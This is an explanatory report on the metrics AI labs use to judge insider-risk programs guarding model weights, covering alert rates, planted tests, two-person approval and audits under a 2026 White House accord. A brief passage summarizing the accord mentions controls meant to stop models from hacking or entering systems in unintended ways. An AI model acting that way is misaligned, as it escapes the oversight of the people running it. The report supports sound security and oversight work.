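A lab's board will rarely look at individual cases, so it has to judge an insider-risk program by the figures it receives. But in an informal survey by INSA, an American association for intelligence and national security professionals, only 32 percent of respondents could determine how effective their own program was. INSA's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022) advises managers to choose figures that help them make decisions, and gives the number of record checks as one that doesn't.

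US government guidance also recommends measurement. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018) builds on the minimum standards for federal agencies. It has 19 elements, one of which is using metrics to judge progress toward the program's objectives, according to ClearanceJobs' *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework Released* (2018). As with the minimum standards, a program could have all 19 elements without working well.

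### Six candidate figures

| Figure | Formula | What moves it besides the risk | How staff could improve it without improving security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening coverage | People with a current check / people with the access in question | Hiring, delays at the screening company | Count a quick check as a full one |
| Alert rate | 1,000 × alerts / average number of staff | New sensors, new thresholds, changes in ordinary work | Exclude a noisy program from the rule |
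| Confirmed share | Alerts traced to the specified harm / all alerts raised in the same period | The threshold, the time allowed for investigation | Count harmless rule-breaking as theft |
| Clearance time | Median days from first alert to written clearance | Workload, the share of easy cases | Close cases without checking them |
| Leaver reviews | Leavers with a completed access review / all leavers | Layoffs, sudden departures | Review a shorter period, or omit contractors |
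| Planted-test detection | Planted thefts detected / planted thefts | The difficulty of the tests | Choose easy tests, or warn the analysts |

Screening coverage can still change after the lab has settled whom to count. Suppose 20 people have access to the weights and all have a current check. If the lab gives access to five new engineers before their checks are complete, coverage falls from 100 to 80 percent. The lab can improve security and restore coverage by withholding access until the checks are done. It can also restore coverage without improving security, by deciding that a one-hour search of court records is enough.

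In leaver reviews, who was missed matters as much as the percentage reviewed. If a lab reviewed 490 of 500 leavers, it can report 98 percent, but the other ten may be contractors whose manager forgot to tell the security team, or people who left for a competitor with a day's notice. The lab should also state how far back each review went, since a 30-day review would have missed Levandowski's download.

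Clearance time measures how long innocent staff stay under suspicion, but an average can hide the worst cases. Suppose the lab clears 90 people in one day each and another ten in 60 days. The median is one day, even though ten people waited two months. A board should also see the longest waits, including those of people whom investigators have not yet cleared. A short clearance time can also mean that investigators closed a case too soon. If Google had closed Ding's case after he signed his statement, it would have recorded a quick clearance.

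INSA recommends looking for other unintended harm, such as interference with whistleblowers. A lab could compare the people it investigates with its staff as a whole. If 2 percent of all staff had reported a safety concern under their own name in the past year, but 20 percent of those under investigation had, the monitoring rules might be picking out whistleblowers. Someone outside the insider-risk team should do the comparison, so that the team doesn't receive a list of critics. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2017) also suggest measuring how monitoring affects employees' performance.

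### Why a rising alert count is ambiguous

Trzeciak (2024), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Programme*, lists a fall in detected incidents as a sign of successful prevention and a rise in reports as a sign of successful detection. Each interpretation can be right, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the figures can make almost any change look like progress.

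The expected number of alerts is

theft days × sensitivity + harmless user-days × false-positive rate.

The second term usually dominates because there are so many harmless user-days. The table starts with the invented lab's daily test and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Alerts per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1,250 | 259 |
| Twice as many thieves | 90 | 1,250 | 268 |
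| Better sensors that catch every theft day but raise 20 percent more false flags | 50 | 1,500 | 310 |
| A lower threshold that catches 95 percent of theft days and doubles the false-positive rate | 48 | 2,500 | 510 |

Doubling the number of thieves raises the alert rate by only about 3 percent, and chance could easily change it that much between years. Lowering the alert threshold almost doubles the rate, even if nobody's behavior has changed. A board that saw the rate jump from 259 to 510 would be wrong to conclude that theft had doubled.

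A lab can separate some of the explanations for a rise in alerts by running last year's rules on this year's logs, with the same thresholds and data sources. If the old rules produce about as many alerts as they did last year, the increase came from the new settings. If they produce more, staff are behaving differently, though the reason may be a product launch or a new coding agent.

Counts are more useful when they cover a single rule. In an invented example from INSA, a company that bans removable drives sees a rise in attempts to connect them. It finds that its policy is unclear and doesn't state the consequences of breaking it. The company rewrites the policy and trains its staff, without having to decide whether any of these employees is a thief, and attempts fall by 25 percent over the next several quarters.

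A falling count is ambiguous too. Trzeciak expects a new program to detect many incidents and a mature one to detect fewer, partly because prevention has improved. But the count would also fall if analysts had added too many exclusions. Planting the same test thefts each year would help show which had happened.

### What a confirmed alert is worth

The confirmed share estimates precision, but a lab can easily improve it by detecting less. Suppose the invented lab raises its threshold until the daily test catches only five of the 50 theft days and produces ten false flags. The confirmed share rises from 3.5 to 33 percent, while the number of missed theft days rises from five to 45. To notice this, the board needs to see the result of the planted tests beside the confirmed share.

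The figure will also make the most recent alerts seem less accurate than older ones, because an analyst may clear a researcher in an hour, but confirming a theft can take months. To compare them fairly, a lab can follow each month's alerts for the same length of time, perhaps six months.

Some programs estimate how much money their confirmed alerts saved. Trzeciak suggests multiplying the number of incidents that led to action by the average loss from such incidents. This gives programs a reason to define incidents broadly. In the earlier example of 200 alerts, investigators found one thief and 45 people who had broken a rule without meaning harm. If the lab acted in all 46 cases and valued each at $10 million, it could claim to have saved $460 million, including $450 million from cases in which nobody was stealing.

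Greitzer and Ferryman propose a way to check a tool without knowing who is guilty. Expert reviewers receive an anonymous, shuffled list of the people the tool ranked highest and others the lab picked at random. The "enrichment ratio" is the share of the tool's choices that the reviewers find worth investigating, divided by the same share of the random choices. In Greitzer and Ferryman's hypothetical example, the reviewers pick 24 of the tool's 50 people and 1 of the 50 random people, so the ratio is 24.

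This ratio is a good test of whether a tool does better than chance at choosing people who interest investigators, but it is less informative about theft. If the reviewers and the tool's designers think that working at night is suspicious, the ratio will be high even if night work has nothing to do with stealing. The numbers in the example are also small. If the reviewers had picked two people from the random group instead of one, the ratio would have dropped to 12. A larger random group would give a steadier result, but it would also expose more innocent employees' records to review.

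### Clean records and perfect scores

A lab with 5,000 staff may tell its board that it had no known thefts last year. Let p be the true number of thefts per staff-year, and suppose for now that the lab discovers every theft. The chance of none in 5,000 staff-years is

(1 − p)^5,000.

If the rate were about 3 in 5,000, the chance of a clean year would be 5 percent. A clean year therefore rules out only rates above that, with 95 percent confidence.

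If the lab discovers a share s of thefts, the limit rises to 3 / (5,000 × s). A clean year is compatible with up to six thefts at a lab that discovers half of them, and with up to 30 at a lab that discovers a tenth. If the invented lab had a one in ten chance of discovering each of its five thieves a year, it would have a clean record in about 59 percent of years.

A lab may also have a clean record because it happens to employ no one who deserves investigation. Greitzer and Ferryman calculate that if one person in 10,000 deserves investigation, a group of 10,000 will contain no such person 37 percent of the time. They recommend testing detectors on larger groups, but few labs have enough staff.

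A lab can use planted tests to measure detection without waiting for a real theft. Suppose the security team detects ten planted thefts out of ten. If its true sensitivity, the share of such thefts it would detect, is s, then the chance of a perfect score is s^10, which equals 5 percent when s is about 74 percent. The result therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that sensitivity is above about 74 percent. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is above 90 percent, the team would need to detect 29 out of 29, and to show that it is above 95 percent, the team would need to detect 59 out of 59.

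The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the thefts the lab is worried about. If all ten are slight variations on one large upload to the same website, they amount to little more than one test, and a single success shows only that the sensitivity is above 5 percent. They would also provide almost no evidence about whether the lab can detect someone photographing a screen. Trzeciak warns that when most employees pass a training test at the first attempt, the test may be too easy. A perfect score on planted thefts can also mean that they were too easy to detect.

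### Figures that need no suspect

Some labs might report a figure based on predictions of people's conduct, such as the number of "high-risk employees". At the invented lab, the yearly test would put about 54 people in that category, of whom about 50 would be innocent. The simplest way for a manager to reduce the number would be to push some of them out. Much of the change from year to year would come from resignations, bad reviews and other events that are weak evidence of theft.

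Figures about access avoid this problem. Suppose the lab reduces the number of people with direct access to the weights from 50 to 20. If those who lose access are as likely to be thieves as those who keep it, the expected number of thieves with access falls by 60 percent. The lab doesn't have to guess the base rate, because the percentage reduction is the same whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

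Two-person approval means that nobody can move the weights unless a second authorized person agrees. The basic figure is

transfers with a valid second approval / all transfers.

If the control worked for 396 of 400 transfers, the figure is 99 percent. The other four may have been urgent repairs in the middle of the night, but the lab knows that the control failed four times. By contrast, when an engineer is flagged for an anomaly, the lab doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

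Staff can also improve this figure without improving security, by approving every request without reading it. A lab can test for that by planting requests with no valid reason and counting how many the second person refuses. It can test the software by trying to move a harmless file without approval. If 300 attempts by varied routes all fail, the lab can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such attempts would succeed. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean year, but a lab can run 300 tests in an afternoon.

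INSA similarly says that a program can't use metrics to prove how many incidents it prevented, but can use them to show how many vulnerabilities it removed. For model weights, figures on access limits and approval therefore seem the best to put first in a board report. These figures are much less useful for a training method that fits in a few sentences, or for a conversation in a meeting room. A lab will still need colleagues' reports and some monitoring to cover those, along with figures on how it treats people who come under suspicion.

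### Responding in steps

A lab should respond differently to a flag on a person than to a failed control. Greitzer and Ferryman describe the dilemma when a tool rates someone who has done nothing wrong as high-risk. Acting on the rating may harm an innocent person and lead to a lawsuit, and confronting them may make a stressful situation worse. Lawyers and counterintelligence staff may prefer to keep watching and collect evidence, while security staff want to protect the company's assets immediately. Fixing a failed control seldom involves this choice because it doesn't accuse anyone.

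One workable scheme has four steps for each.

| Step | Flag on a person | Failure of a control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst checks project and on-call records without seeing the person's name | The system's owner closes the gap the same day |
| 2 | An analyst reads the person's logs, saves them and temporarily blocks large transfers | Analysts check whether anyone used the gap |
| 3 | An investigator asks for an explanation, and an independent expert assesses it | Testers try to use the gap again |
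| 4 | Legal, personnel and security staff jointly decide on suspension or referral to the police | Executives review any gap that exposed the weights or reopened, and inform the board |

A lab should move a flag on a person to the next step only if the flag passes the cost-based threshold for that step, and otherwise close the case. The lab should always take the first three steps for a failed control.

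Suppose an audit finds that 12 former contractors can still log in to a server that holds model weights. The lab closes all 12 accounts that day without suspecting anyone. If the logs show that one account copied files last week, the lab opens an inquiry into that account, first checking whether its owner was the person using it.

In INSA's example, the program manager reviews the figures weekly, executives receive them quarterly, and the board receives them once a year. A yearly report may be enough to show the board trends in minor breaches, but a year is too long to wait to learn that the controls on the weights failed. Reports to the board can leave out names until a case reaches the fourth step.

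### What the White House accord asks of boards and auditors

Boards at the largest developers may soon receive more reports on safety controls. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four layers:

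- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from those running the controls and from the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

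None of these layers mentions employees, contractors or insider risk. The first layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns what models can do and whether they behave as intended. A company could therefore satisfy it without counting how many people can copy its weights.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already had several of the practices in place.

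The original text gave no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the team and the auditor will "monitor model safety", a description that again leaves out insider risk. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

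The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Desai's concern that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for a broad endorsement applies to insider risk. A favorable report on model safety could easily reassure people about the security of the weights, even if the auditor never checked who had access to them.

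A lab can close this gap by giving the same committee its insider-risk figures and including them in the auditor's contract. The auditor could recalculate the figures from the original records, choose the planted tests so that the insider-risk team can't pick easy ones, and recheck a random sample of closed cases. If it reviewed 30 cleared cases and agreed with every decision, the board could be 95 percent confident that the auditor would dispute fewer than about one in ten of the rest.
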